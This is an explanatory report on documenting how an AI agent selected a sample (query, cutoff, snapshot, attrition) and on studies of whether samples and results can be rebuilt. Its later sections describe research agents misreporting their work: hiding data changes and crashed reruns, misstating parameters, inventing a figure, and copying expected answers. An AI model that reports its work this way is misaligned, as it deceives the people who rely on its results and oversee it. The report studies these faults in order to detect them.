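The statement below continues the invented example at a threshold of 0.70, where 1,200 messages passed and the agent reported 30 per cent. "Model M" and "embedding model E" stand in for real product names.

| Field | Entry | Who or what set it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of the messages about billing express frustration? | The manager, 2 September 2026 |
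| Population and unit | All customer messages about billing. Each message counts once, and the 1,200 messages come from 1,040 customers | The agent, before the search |
| Collection and snapshot | Customer message archive, 100,000 messages, copy of 1 September 2026 | Software default (the latest nightly copy) |
| Date window | 1 January 2024 to 31 August 2026, which is the whole archive | The agent, before the search, as the manager named no period |
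| Query as run | "I was charged the wrong amount and nobody will explain my invoice" | The agent, after seeing how many messages "billing" and "invoice, charge, refund" returned |
| Scoring | Cosine similarity, embedding model E version 2.1, index of 1 September 2026 | Software default |
| Cutoff | Similarity of at least 0.70, with no top-k limit | The agent, which lowered it from the default of 0.80 after 400 messages passed and before labelling any |
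| Exclusions, in order | Automatic replies, exact duplicates, messages not in English | The data pipeline, before the agent started |
| Minimum group size | None, as there is no breakdown | The agent, before the search |
| Tool limits | 50 results per page, and the agent fetched all 24 pages. Every message fitted into the context length | Software default |
| Model and prompts | Model M, version of 14 August 2026, for searching and labelling. Attached file gives all prompts in full | The company's IT team chose the model before the search. The agent wrote the labelling prompt after the search |
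| Runs and retries | One complete run. Two of 30 labelling batches failed, and the agent repeated each once | The IT team set the retry limit before the search |
| Validation | A member of the billing team read 100 retrieved messages, drawn at random, and judged 92 to be about billing. Nobody has measured recall | The manager requested the check after seeing the result |
| Cohort file | List of the 1,200 message IDs, checksum 9f3c…e21a | The agent, straight after the search |

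The attrition table starts before the agent's own work, because the data pipeline had already removed some records.

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All items in the message store | | 112,400 |
| Pipeline drops automatic replies | 7,900 | 104,500 |
| Pipeline drops exact duplicates | 2,600 | 101,900 |
| Pipeline drops messages not in English | 1,900 | 100,000 |
| Agent applies the date window | 0 | 100,000 |
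| Search drops messages scoring below 0.70 | 98,800 | 1,200 |
| Page limit and context length | 0 | 1,200 |
| Messages the agent could not label | 0 | 1,200 |

The rows with a zero are worth keeping because they show that the page limit existed and made no difference. Without them, the reader could not tell whether there was a limit or whether it affected the results.

The checksum in the last row of the statement is a short code that software computes from a file, in this case the list of message IDs. Changing a single ID would give a different code. If somebody reruns the search on the same snapshot and sorts the IDs in the same way, they can compare the two codes to check whether the lists are identical, without publishing the IDs. If the codes differ, they don't show which messages changed, so the company still needs to keep the list.

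A careful reader could identify the analysis's main weakness from this statement, which includes a query worded like a complaint but no measurement of recall. The reader couldn't work out that the true figure was 25 per cent, but would have good reason to doubt the reported 30 per cent.

In a chat window, nobody wants fourteen rows. A version in three sentences could read:

> Of the 1,200 messages that best matched the query "I was charged the wrong amount and nobody will explain my invoice", 355 (30 per cent) express frustration. The search covered 100,000 English-language messages in the archive copy of 1 September 2026 and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.70 under embedding model E 2.1. The agent lowered this cutoff from 0.80 after seeing only 400 messages pass, but before labelling any. Nobody has checked how many billing messages the search missed, and the query may match angry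 messages more often than others. The full statement is attached.

This version avoids the phrase "30 per cent of billing messages", which would describe a set that the agent never identified.

### Which fields are indispensable

A field is indispensable if, without it, a reader can't tell which records the percentage describes or can't attempt to rebuild that set. The selection rule most clearly meets this test. *The REporting of Studies Conducted Using Observational Routinely-Collected Health Data (RECORD) Statement* reports that when RECORD's developers surveyed people who work with health data, the algorithms for identifying diseases and exposures were among the highest-rated items for inclusion. For a retrieved cohort, the rule consists of the query, the embedding model and the threshold or top-k value, and omitting any one makes the other two nearly useless.

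The statement also needs the snapshot date and the exclusions in the order they were applied. The counts before and after each step give the denominator and help anyone rebuilding the cohort find mistakes. An analyst who ends up with 1,350 messages instead of 1,200 can't locate the source of the difference from the totals alone, but if her count first differs from the table at the duplicates step, she can check how she handled duplicates.

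Another reason the statement must include when the cutoff was set is that an investigator may not be able to find this out later. An investigator with access to the company's systems might recover a missing threshold from the code or a missing date from the index, but if nobody recorded that the agent had first tried a threshold of 0.80, the final code and data would not show it.

A reader who has the query and threshold can rebuild the cohort without knowing which version of the model wrote the query. The version still matters for the frustration labels. If a model decides which records belong in the sample, the statement must include that model's version and the prompt containing the criterion. Brackin's three model judges differed in strictness under the same instructions, so a written criterion without a model name leaves the cutoff partly undefined.

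REFORMS rightly includes details such as the computer's memory or operating system, since they affect whether old code will run again. But these details can usually stay in the run log, because they seldom affect which messages score above 0.70.

### Matching the detail to the stakes

A manager who wants a rough idea of customers' mood before a meeting needs only the three sentences. If the company will use the percentage to decide whether to replace its billing system, the decision-makers need the full statement and the attrition table, and someone should have validated the search. For a published finding, or one that affects people's medical treatment or benefits, the company should also set the cutoff in writing before the agent searches, and keep the snapshot and the run log. The requirements should increase with the harm a wrong figure could do, the difficulty of reversing the decision,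 and the difficulty of reaching someone who can answer the reader's questions about the sample.

An agent often can't tell how much will depend on its answer. The manager may ask out of curiosity in September and paste the figure into a board paper in November. By then the index has changed, and the default threshold may have changed too. The software should therefore save the complete statement at the time of every analysis, and vary only how much of it the reader sees at first. Saving most fields takes little work because the software already holds their values. Validation is the exception because it takes a person's time, so a low-stakes statement can record that nobody has done it.

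REFORMS is a precedent for this kind of flexibility. Kapoor and colleagues do not require strict adherence to every question. They suggest that authors and referees decide which ones are relevant, but ask authors to justify any they leave blank. An agent could follow the same rule and write "not measured" or "the tool does not report this" instead of leaving a field empty. Without that rule, an agent could omit the inconvenient fields and describe its statement as proportionate.

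### Length, confidentiality and closed search systems

Long statements burden readers as well as authors. For code lists, which can run to many pages, Benchimol and colleagues addressed this problem by recommending an online supplement or a data repository, with a link in the main article. A list that authors host on their own site should stay available for at least ten years. Vaccaro concedes that detailed planning takes time and can commit researchers to an analysis they later think second-best, but considers the alternative, a literature with an unknowable rate of false findings, worse.

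Neither reply fully addresses the worry that a complete statement may hide its most important line. A reader may skip fourteen rows and miss that the agent changed the cutoff. The short version therefore has to contain the facts most likely to change a reader's mind. If the agent chooses those facts, it may pick harmless ones. It is safer to use a fixed template that always gives the query, the cutoff, any change to the cutoff and the validation status, in that order.

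Publishing an agent's code would not shorten the disclosure. The ISPE-ISPOR paper encourages sharing code but calls for a description in ordinary language in every case.

The objection about confidential data is stronger, since a company can't publish its customers' messages. Privacy rules and data licences often prevent medical researchers from sharing their records too, which is one reason the ISPE-ISPOR checklist concentrates on the decisions. Companies and researchers can still publish the rule without the records. Outsiders then can't rerun the analysis, but they can judge whether the rule was reasonable and apply it to their own data. For sensitive datasets, Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing the data on application, or releasing synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Synthetic messages would let a reader test the agent's code,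 but they probably wouldn't reproduce the similarity scores closely enough for the reader to check the cohort.

Even the rule and the counts can reveal confidential information. A query may contain a customer's name, and an attrition table showing that one record was excluded because of a rare disease may identify a patient. The author can replace the name with a description and report small counts as "fewer than 10". A bank that searches for signs of fraud also has a reason to keep its exact threshold secret, because fraudsters who knew it could more easily stay below it.

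When confidentiality prevents a company from publishing the complete statement, the company can give it to an auditor who has access to the archive and a duty of confidentiality. The auditor reruns the search, compares the counts and the checksum, and publishes only whether they match. This is weaker than open disclosure because readers have to trust the auditor, and it costs more, so it makes sense mainly where the stakes are high. Because the auditor can check the settings privately, confidentiality is no excuse for failing to record them.

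An analyst who uses a proprietary search system may not know the rule that selected the results, because the system may rank them by a formula that its maker keeps secret and changes without notice. Medical researchers have met this problem with commercial indices of patients' illnesses, whose makers protect the underlying code lists. Benchimol and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes can't publish such lists, and ask them to explain why, name the owner and discuss how the omission affects anyone trying to evaluate or replicate the study. They consider it inconsistent with scientific transparency for researchers to withhold their own lists as intellectual property.

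Rethlefsen and colleagues similarly recommend that authors who use a "related articles" feature with an undisclosed method name the tool and list the starting articles, even though nobody may be able to get the same results later. An agent that uses a closed search product can report the product, the date, the exact query, the number of results and any limit on them, and state that the ranking method is unknown to it. It should also save the IDs of the records it received, because the search may never return the same set again. If the collection is public, publishing those IDs lets readers examine the cohort even though they can't reproduce the search.

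A cutoff is hardest to disclose when a company searches a private archive with a closed product, because the company can't publish the records and doesn't know the full rule the product used to select them. An auditor could still read the retrieved messages and a random sample of the rest to see what the search missed. If the company won't allow an audit, it can still report the percentage, but only as a description of the 1,200 messages that a particular product returned on a particular day.

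## Whether others can rebuild the sample from the description

The full cutoff statement for the billing analysis is meant to let someone with the same archive select the same 1,200 messages. Researchers have tested whether written descriptions let others rebuild samples from medical records, surveys and cancer registries, first with human analysts and more recently with agents. Most of the descriptions they tested were much less detailed than the billing statement, so the tests are better evidence of what goes wrong when settings are missing than of how well a full statement would work.

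### 150 medical studies rebuilt blind

The largest test of medical database studies is the REPEAT project, whose results Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They selected 250 studies, published between 2011 and mid-2017, that used at least one of four databases, three of American insurance claims and one of British general-practice records. Two people separately graded each paper on 54 items, such as how it defined the date a patient entered the study, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

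The project then tried to reproduce 150 of these studies. Its teams had licences for the same databases and years of data. They followed the papers, appendices and other public material, and where a setting was missing, they made an informed assumption and recorded it. They didn't know the published results while they worked, so they couldn't adjust their assumptions to match them.

Only 54 per cent of the graded papers included an attrition table or flow diagram. Most (89 per cent) defined the entry date, but at most 55 per cent explained how they calculated the time a patient was on a drug, which depends on assumptions about early refills and missed doses. Wang and colleagues grouped the settings for comparative studies into six categories, and in the median study the team had to make assumptions in four of them. Only 3 of the 250 papers needed no assumption in any category.

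In 21 per cent of the studies, the rebuilt cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the published one. The median rebuilt cohort was about a tenth larger than the original, perhaps because authors forget to mention exclusions more often than inclusions.

The lung-disease study with the 26 per cent gap shows how several small omissions can combine. The diagnosis codes were missing, so the team used a list from a quality scheme run by the British health service. The paper also left unclear whether the authors chose each patient's entry date before or after applying the inclusion rules. Suppose a patient's first diagnosis has no confirming tests near it but a later one does. The patient drops out if the analyst fixes the entry date at the first diagnosis and then applies the rules, but enters at the later date if the analyst applies the rules first.

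A detailed description can also conflict with a source it cites. In a study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, the methods section counted an outcome only if its code was the primary diagnosis for a hospital stay, but the paper it cited for this definition accepted the code in any position. The team tried both definitions when rebuilding the study. The published hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the outcome occurs in two groups, was 0.6 times the rebuilt one when only primary diagnoses counted and 1.4 times when any position counted, so neither definition clearly matched what the study had done.

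Asking the authors was only sometimes useful. Wang and colleagues wrote to the authors for each of the 150 studies and received 81 replies. In 26 of these, the authors gave helpful clarification or accepted the team's assumptions.

### Why many estimates survived

Despite these differences in the samples, the rebuilt effects were usually close to the published ones. The correlation between original and rebuilt effect sizes was 0.85. Their median ratio was 1.0, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.9 to 1.1. The effect sizes agreed about as well when the cohort sizes differed greatly as when they were similar.

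One likely reason is that a comparative study reports a ratio between two groups in the same cohort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of patients on drug A die and 5 per cent of those on drug B. A reader who doesn't know about an exclusion rebuilds a sicker cohort, in which 15 per cent and 7.5 per cent die. The ratio is 2 in both cohorts because leaving out the exclusion raised both risks by half. A missing rule changes the ratio only if it affects the two groups differently, for example if the study excluded people with heart disease and doctors mostly gave those people drug A.

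Original and rebuilt results can still differ seriously with a correlation of 0.85. In 38 per cent of the comparative studies, the two ratios differed by more than about 22 per cent. In 18 per cent, they showed effects in opposite directions, although a small change is enough to cause this when an effect is close to zero. In 16 per cent, one result was clearly significant (a p-value of 0.01 or less) while the other was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

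An error in an absolute figure is not cancelled by a similar error in a comparison group. Most of the rebuilt absolute figures were still close to the originals, but 11 per cent of the outcome risks and 17 per cent of the figures describing patients at the start differed by more than 10 percentage points. One breast cancer study reported that 97 per cent of its patients scored zero on a "modified" index of other illnesses. The rebuilt figure was 12 per cent, because the standard index counts cancer as an illness. When the team removed cancer from the index, the figure rose to 74 per cent, which suggests that the study had also removed it but differed from the rebuilt version in at least one other way.

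The manager's 30 per cent is also an absolute figure, so a poorly rebuilt sample is more likely to change it than to change a comparison. If the manager had asked whether customers of one product are more frustrated than customers of another, the answer might well be the same in such a sample.

Wang and colleagues found little evidence that any single reporting item predicted which effects they could reproduce. For example, whether a study published the codes for a patient characteristic did not explain whether the team could match its prevalence, which also depended on the time window, the care setting and the rules for entering the cohort. An agent that discloses its similarity threshold but omits the query and the snapshot would probably help readers similarly little.

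### Economists who started from the same data

The medical teams were rebuilding other people's cohorts, while economists have measured how much analysts diverge when given the same task. In *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics*, Huntington-Klein, Arenas and colleagues (2021) had seven researchers replicate each of two published results. No two of them reported the same sample size. Many of the choices they made differently were ones researchers would probably not report in a publication.

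A larger project, reported in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025), had 146 teams complete the same task three times to find out which choices matter most. The teams first worked with few constraints, then with a shared research design, and finally with the same design and data that the organisers had already cleaned. The project measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the distance between the teams a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. For sample sizes, this range was 295,187 in the first round, 29,144 in the second and effectively zero in the third.

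The shared design therefore removed about nine-tenths of the spread in sample sizes, and the rest disappeared only when teams used the same cleaned data. That is encouraging for cutoff statements, but a remaining spread of 29,144 records is large for teams that were supposed to be doing the same thing. The spread in estimated effects was 4.0 percentage points in the second round, slightly more than in the first. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not fully follow the prescribed protocol, so even an adequate description can fail if its readers don't follow it.

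With cleaned data, the spread in effects fell to 2.4 points. Teams with nearly the same sample size still got different answers because they had other choices to make. Rebuilding a cohort exactly is only part of reproducing a result, though it matters more for a simple percentage than for a regression.

### Agents that see only the methods and the data

Agents can now do this rebuilding at a scale few human teams could manage. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested them on 48 papers in economics and political science. A replication institute had already confirmed that the original code and data reproduced the published results, so errors in those results could not alone explain a failure. A language model extracted each paper's description of its methods and left out the numbers. The agents received this description, the original data and blank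 copies of the tables, and had to write new code to fill in the tables.

The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right in 85 to 91 per cent of the cases where they produced one. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the best agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. The strongest models matched the published value exactly for a little over 40 per cent of coefficients.

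Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the new code with the original and trace each discrepancy to a cause. The most common cause was that the paper described the original code incompletely or incorrectly, followed by the agents' own mistakes. These attributions are uncertain, because people who checked 49 of them confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10.

In one of their examples, a paper's data identified political parties by code, but the paper didn't mention that 200 meant the Democrats. One agent assumed the code was 100 and another assumed 200, so the second came closer to the published results because it guessed correctly. Successfully rebuilding a sample is therefore weak evidence that its description was complete, and this evidence gets weaker as agents improve, because more capable agents fill more of the gaps correctly without reporting it.

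The guesses also vary between attempts. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers, 25 to 32 per cent of the paired coefficients from the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A company could use this variation to test a cutoff statement by giving the statement and the snapshot to several agents and comparing the lists of messages they return. Any differences between the lists would show which settings the statement needs to specify.

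### Four choices that a paper left out

One paper shows how ordinary the missing settings can be. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether prompts can sway an agent's conclusions, but it also tests whether two agents, Claude Code and Codex, can reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for welfare policies. The information the agents received ranged from little more than the research question to the original code, and they ran ten times under each condition.

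Four choices in the original analysis appeared in neither the paper nor its supplement:

- In the 1996 survey, an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered. An agent that recognises the code can treat the income as missing, which may remove the person from the analysis. An agent that doesn't recognise it keeps somebody with an income of almost a million.
- The original authors filled in a value for self-employment for people outside the labour force. If an agent leaves it blank, standard regression software drops those people.
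- The two survey waves recorded education with different codes, which the authors had merged into three categories.
- The statistical model needed one country as its reference point. (This should not normally change who is in the sample, although Alizadeh and colleagues count it among the sample-construction choices.)

Each choice had more than one defensible reading, and the agents read them differently from run to run, so the sample for a given outcome varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. Both agents reproduced every coefficient exactly when they had the archived script, which settled all four choices. Without the script, Claude Code matched on average fewer than 1 per cent of coefficients to the third decimal place, and Codex matched 1.1 per cent from the methods alone and 39 per cent when it also had the published results. Once they had a description of the model, the agents still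 got the direction and significance right for more than 90 per cent of the coefficients. In Wang and colleagues' medical studies, written descriptions also produced approximate agreement but poor agreement on exact samples.

The agents' instructions included the names of the survey columns, the country codes and much of the education coding. The paper gives none of these, so someone working from it alone would have had to guess more than the agents did.

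None of the first three choices looks like a cutoff. An analyst asked to list the sample selection rules might leave them out in good faith, because they feel like tidying the data. An agent filling in a template from memory could do the same. The attrition table offers some protection, because removing rows during cleaning lowers the count, and the drop needs an explanation.

### What code adds, and where it fails

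If the archived script is enough to rebuild the sample, companies might do better to publish the agent's code than to describe the sample. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested how well results can be reproduced from code and data alone. Their benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers. For 211 of the tasks, the original code had given identical results in three manual runs. For the other 10, the materials were too incomplete for anyone to reproduce the result.

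Claude Code completed 93.4 per cent of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1 per cent. Since the tasks were known to be feasible, these scores measure the agents' ability and are weak evidence of how reproducible social science is. The results do show that code that once ran can be hard to run again. Codex produced no answer for 17.8 per cent of the tasks, often because a script needed a missing software package or pointed to a folder on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed such problems every time, and newer models can presumably do so more easily.

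The results on the 10 impossible tasks are more worrying for anyone who wants to use agents as checkers. Both agents recognised all 10 as impossible when they had only the code and the data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the results also often copied them.

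This is a problem for cutoff statements because the attrition table contains the counts an agent would need to fake a match. An agent told to expect 1,200 messages can adjust its reading of the exclusions until it gets 1,200, and these may not be the same messages. A fair test would withhold the percentage and the counts until the agent has submitted its list, then reveal the table to help locate any difference.

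### When the records are no longer there

Others can rebuild a sample from code or a description only if the original records still exist in their original form. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* that, for the 20 papers based on a US cancer registry, the lack of such records caused more failures than anything else. Their agent reproduced 77.4 per cent of the 2,190 claims to within 5 per cent of the published value. Another 3.5 per cent were close, and 420 (19.2 per cent) failed. The success rate ranged from 99.5 per cent for a paper on bone cancer to 53.3 per cent for one on cervical cancer.

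| Cause of failure | Claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data missing, or apparently revised since publication | 251 | 59.8% |
| Error by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper and documentation do not fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable, so the agent approximated it | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unresolved | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |

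Thirteen of the agent's 48 errors, or about 0.6 per cent of all the claims, came from building the wrong cohort. This low rate needs some caution because the agent had the full paper, including the numbers it was trying to reach, which made its task easier than that of Wang and colleagues' blinded teams. A cohort could also differ slightly from the original and still give a figure within 5 per cent.

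The registry, SEER, combines the records of regional cancer registries, which researchers use in standard groupings. SEER 9 contains nine regions, and SEER 13 and SEER 18 add more. The National Cancer Institute, which maintains SEER, left Detroit out of its April 2022 release, so the three groupings became SEER 8, SEER 12 and SEER 17.

A paper from 2015 describes its cohort in full as every thyroid cancer in SEER 13 diagnosed between 1992 and 2010, with every code and exclusion listed. A reader who follows these instructions on a current release gets patients from only twelve regions, because the release does not include Detroit. An older SEER 9 file still includes Detroit's patients, but Liu and colleagues explain that they are difficult to pick out because the individual records do not identify the exact registry they came from.

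Liu and colleagues limited their benchmark to papers that use SEER 9, partly because those cohorts were still available. Problems with the data still caused most of the failures. For example, an earlier release had changed the default definition of a malignant tumour, which removed about 10,000 borderline cases, most of them ovarian. Some fields on radiation treatment were also unavailable. The share of claims that anyone could reproduce today is probably lower for papers that use SEER 13 or SEER 18.

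Such changes are common. The benzodiazepine cohort came out larger and sicker in REPEAT for the same reason, and another of that project's data providers changed how it recorded deaths because of privacy concerns. Yet Wang and colleagues found that papers rarely, if ever, identified the version of the data, partly because medical databases have no common system for numbering versions. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) describes the same problem with financial data. Two downloads of the same series can differ if the provider does not preserve each version. Other researchers have shown this for the Fama-French factors, which economists use to explain share returns.

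A company's message archive probably changes faster than a cancer registry. Customers edit or delete messages, staff merge duplicate accounts, and the software provider may replace the embedding model and recalculate every vector. The date of the archive copy identifies the version the agent used, but the date is of little use unless the company has kept that copy.

### What words, code and a snapshot each contribute

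A written description lets readers judge whether the sample suits the question and apply the same rule to next year's messages or another company's archive, where the original code may not run. The evidence suggests that readers working from a description can usually get close to the original estimate, especially for comparisons, but often can't recover the exact sample because authors overlook settings that they don't regard as choices.

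Code records those settings whether or not anyone noticed them. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what the analysts did and that the paper should explain why. That division is sensible for reproducing a number, but less so for judging whether the sample was reasonable. A script also leaves out what other programs do. The agent's script for the billing analysis would show the call to the search tool with a threshold of 0.70, but not the tool's default settings or the pipeline that removed duplicates.

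A snapshot does not explain the sample, but neither the description nor the code can reliably reproduce the sample without one. For semantic search, the company should keep the messages, the index, which holds the vector of every message, and the vector of the query. Anyone could then compute the similarity scores with the cosine formula and apply the 0.70 threshold without the embedding model. With only the messages, they would have to recalculate the vectors, and would need to know whether the software had included subject lines and quoted replies and how it had handled messages too long for the model. Different choices would shift the scores and move some messages across the threshold. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can recalculate the vectors.

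Some snapshots cannot stay complete, because a company may have to delete a customer's messages on request. The list of message IDs lets a checker work out how much the deletions could have changed the result. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 billing messages have been deleted before somebody checks. The list shows that exactly 12 are missing. If all 12 expressed frustration, the share among the remaining messages is 343 out of 1,188, or 28.9 per cent. If none did, it is 355 out of 1,188, or 29.9 per cent. A checker who finds a figure between these limits has no reason to suspect the original count. Without the list, the checker would see a smaller cohort but could not tell whether messages had been deleted or the rules had been read differently.

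## Whether the statement matches what the agent did

Someone who follows the billing statement and gets 1,350 messages instead of 1,200 will probably look for a missing setting, but the statement could also be false. The agent that ran the analysis usually writes the disclosure too, at the end of a session in which it may have tried several queries and thresholds. If it writes the disclosure from whatever text remains in its context, "similarity of at least 0.70" may not be the value the search tool received.

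### How statements go wrong

An agent can leave a parameter out of its report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers an invented classification task and the data for it. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data, and in another it generated its own. Faster prototyping was recorded in the log as the reason, but neither paper mentioned the change. The other system, The AI Scientist v2, used partial data or data it had generated in five of its 20 runs and did not always disclose it. In three of those runs it reported 100 per cent accuracy, although Luo and colleagues had flipped enough labels in the supplied data to limit any method to about 70 or 80 per cent.

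An agent can also misstate a parameter. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent scientific papers and submit their code and logs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the verdicts of the language model that judged the 135 submissions. Typical faults in the submissions were claiming 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320, and claiming ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Errors this small look plausible, so a reader has no reason to check them.

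Another fault is omitting a failed or discarded attempt. In a clinical analysis described in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), the agent's script crashed. The agent corrected it, reran it and reported the second set of results without mentioning the crash.

Finally, an agent may report a figure that its analysis never produced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5 mini that removed half the connections in a small neural network. The agent reported that the network now used about 596 picojoules of energy, but its data file gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the removal. It had halved the number in its prose, assuming that hardware would skip the missing connections. The validation row of a cutoff statement is probably the most exposed to this fault, because no search tool produces the sentence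 "a member of the billing team read 100 messages".

Agents seem to report numbers from the wrong experiment, measure or run more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were real results, and 53 of those results lacked support. Forty-seven of the 53 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were missing from the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them. The billing agent would make the more common mistake if it reported a threshold of 0.70 with the count of 400 from its abandoned search at 0.80. A program that checked only whether "400" appears in the log would pass it. In the labelled samples, such a check accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers.

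### A clinical analysis compared with its logs

The clinical evaluation used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a disease that damages the retina. The original authors had released their data and script, so the evaluators knew the correct cohort sizes and results. They gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes: an ordinary chat, a coding tool, and a more autonomous mode called Cowork. In each mode, the agent proposed research questions, wrote and carried out an analysis plan based on stated aims, or carried out a plan written by the investigators. The evaluators ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen involved analysing the data, and 17 of those finished.

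The evaluators compared each summary of results with the execution log line by line, and the numbers matched in nearly all runs. In several runs, the model reported a cohort of 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, which was the number its code had produced, even though it could recall the published study's figure of 5,978 when asked without any data.

The undisclosed rerun was the main exception. The agent planned to treat sharpness of vision as a continuous measure, in steps of five letters on an eye chart, but its script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. Fixing a crashed script is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the final summary can't tell this rerun from one the agent made because it disliked the first result.

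A clinician also graded the 17 longer narrative summaries on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original paper. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria, seven had a minor issue on one, and two had serious errors. One included the claim that a drug was superior for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference. The other had patients with better initial vision keeping good vision for a shorter time, when they actually kept it for longer. That error came from the code, and the summary included a confident explanation of the incorrect result.

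### Why repeating the run missed the error

The cohort of 5,794 eyes was 184 too small because the agent used a strict inequality ("more than") where the reference analysis used "at least". The agent made this error in all six chat and coding runs in which it wrote its own plan, and in one of the three Cowork runs. An analyst who took the most common cohort size from these nine runs would have chosen the wrong one, which appeared in seven of the nine.

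Repeating an analysis catches errors that vary from run to run, but these six runs used the same model, data and prompt, so they may share errors. If the prompt doesn't say whether to include the cutoff value and the model tends to write "more than", six matching runs provide little more evidence than one. Agreement would be good evidence of a correct result if errors were independent. If each run then had a 10 per cent chance of making a particular error, the chance of all six making it would be one in a million.

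Runs given the investigators' plan, which spelled out who was eligible, mostly got the boundary right. According to the article's text, every completed run with this plan had the correct cohort size, although the table lists 5,809 for one of them. But the runs that adopted the recommended data structure shared a new error. They included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. A disclosure copied from the plan would therefore have described an analysis that those runs did not perform.

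It's better to vary what the runs have in common, for example by having a different model, or a person who hasn't seen the code, write the selection again from the description. The company could also easily test the boundary by adding a message dated 1 January 2024 to a test copy of the archive and checking whether a window starting on that date includes it.

### What auditors find in code and logs

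Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see a project's logs and code as well as its paper. They studied four faults: choosing unsuitable test datasets, letting test data leak into training, using a misleading measure, and trying several versions but reporting the one that did best on the test data. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

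| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Among projects with selective reporting of versions, the share it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent once it had the logs and code.

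False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where presumably fewer than half of reports have any given fault. If 10 reports in every 100 were faulty, the same auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound ones. A current model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand, so the test may not reflect how hard naturally occurring faults are to find.

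An auditor with the code can also rerun it, but getting the same number does not show that the report describes the code accurately. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 code repositories and reports from an automated research system. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was missing. A manual audit of the remaining 96 found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code in 28. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 repositories, but in eight of these the code did not match the report.

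The billing agent could make the same mistake by reporting a search for "invoice" when its code had searched for "complaint". Shen and colleagues' program, ReAgent, compares the code with the report's claims before running anything. This step caught seven of the eight cases. Overall, ReAgent's verdicts on both the code and the rerun agreed with the manual audit for 71 per cent of repositories, so it is more useful for deciding what a person should examine than for replacing that person.

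### Reports that link each statement to code

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, cites a source for every statement in its reports, either a published paper or a notebook (a file containing code and its output). Its developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*), asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The experts found 79.4 per cent of the statements accurate, with rates of 85.5 per cent for those based on data analysis and 57.9 per cent for those that interpreted results. The experts did not see the cited code, so these figures measure how often the statements were true, not whether each citation led to the computation behind its statement.

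An outside audit has the same limit. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) re-analysed the data behind three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology and compared each result with those from random genes or gene sets. They judged one finding well supported, one uncertain and one false. The false finding was based on four cell lines, and about 76 per cent of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong.

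Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests the connection between a number in the paper and the agent's result files, without needing the agent to supply links. It looks for entries in the files that round to the same value as the number, then scores each entry by how many words its label and location share with the sentence or table cell containing the number. To guard against coincidence, it repeats the scoring with ten false values close to the real one (ranging from 0.4573 to 0.4593 for 0.4583) and certifies the number only if the real value outscores them all.

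Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications, or 92 per cent. But the program left most numbers uncertified, and in the final test 19 of the 31 uncertified results had a proper source. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but the lack of certification is only weak evidence that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

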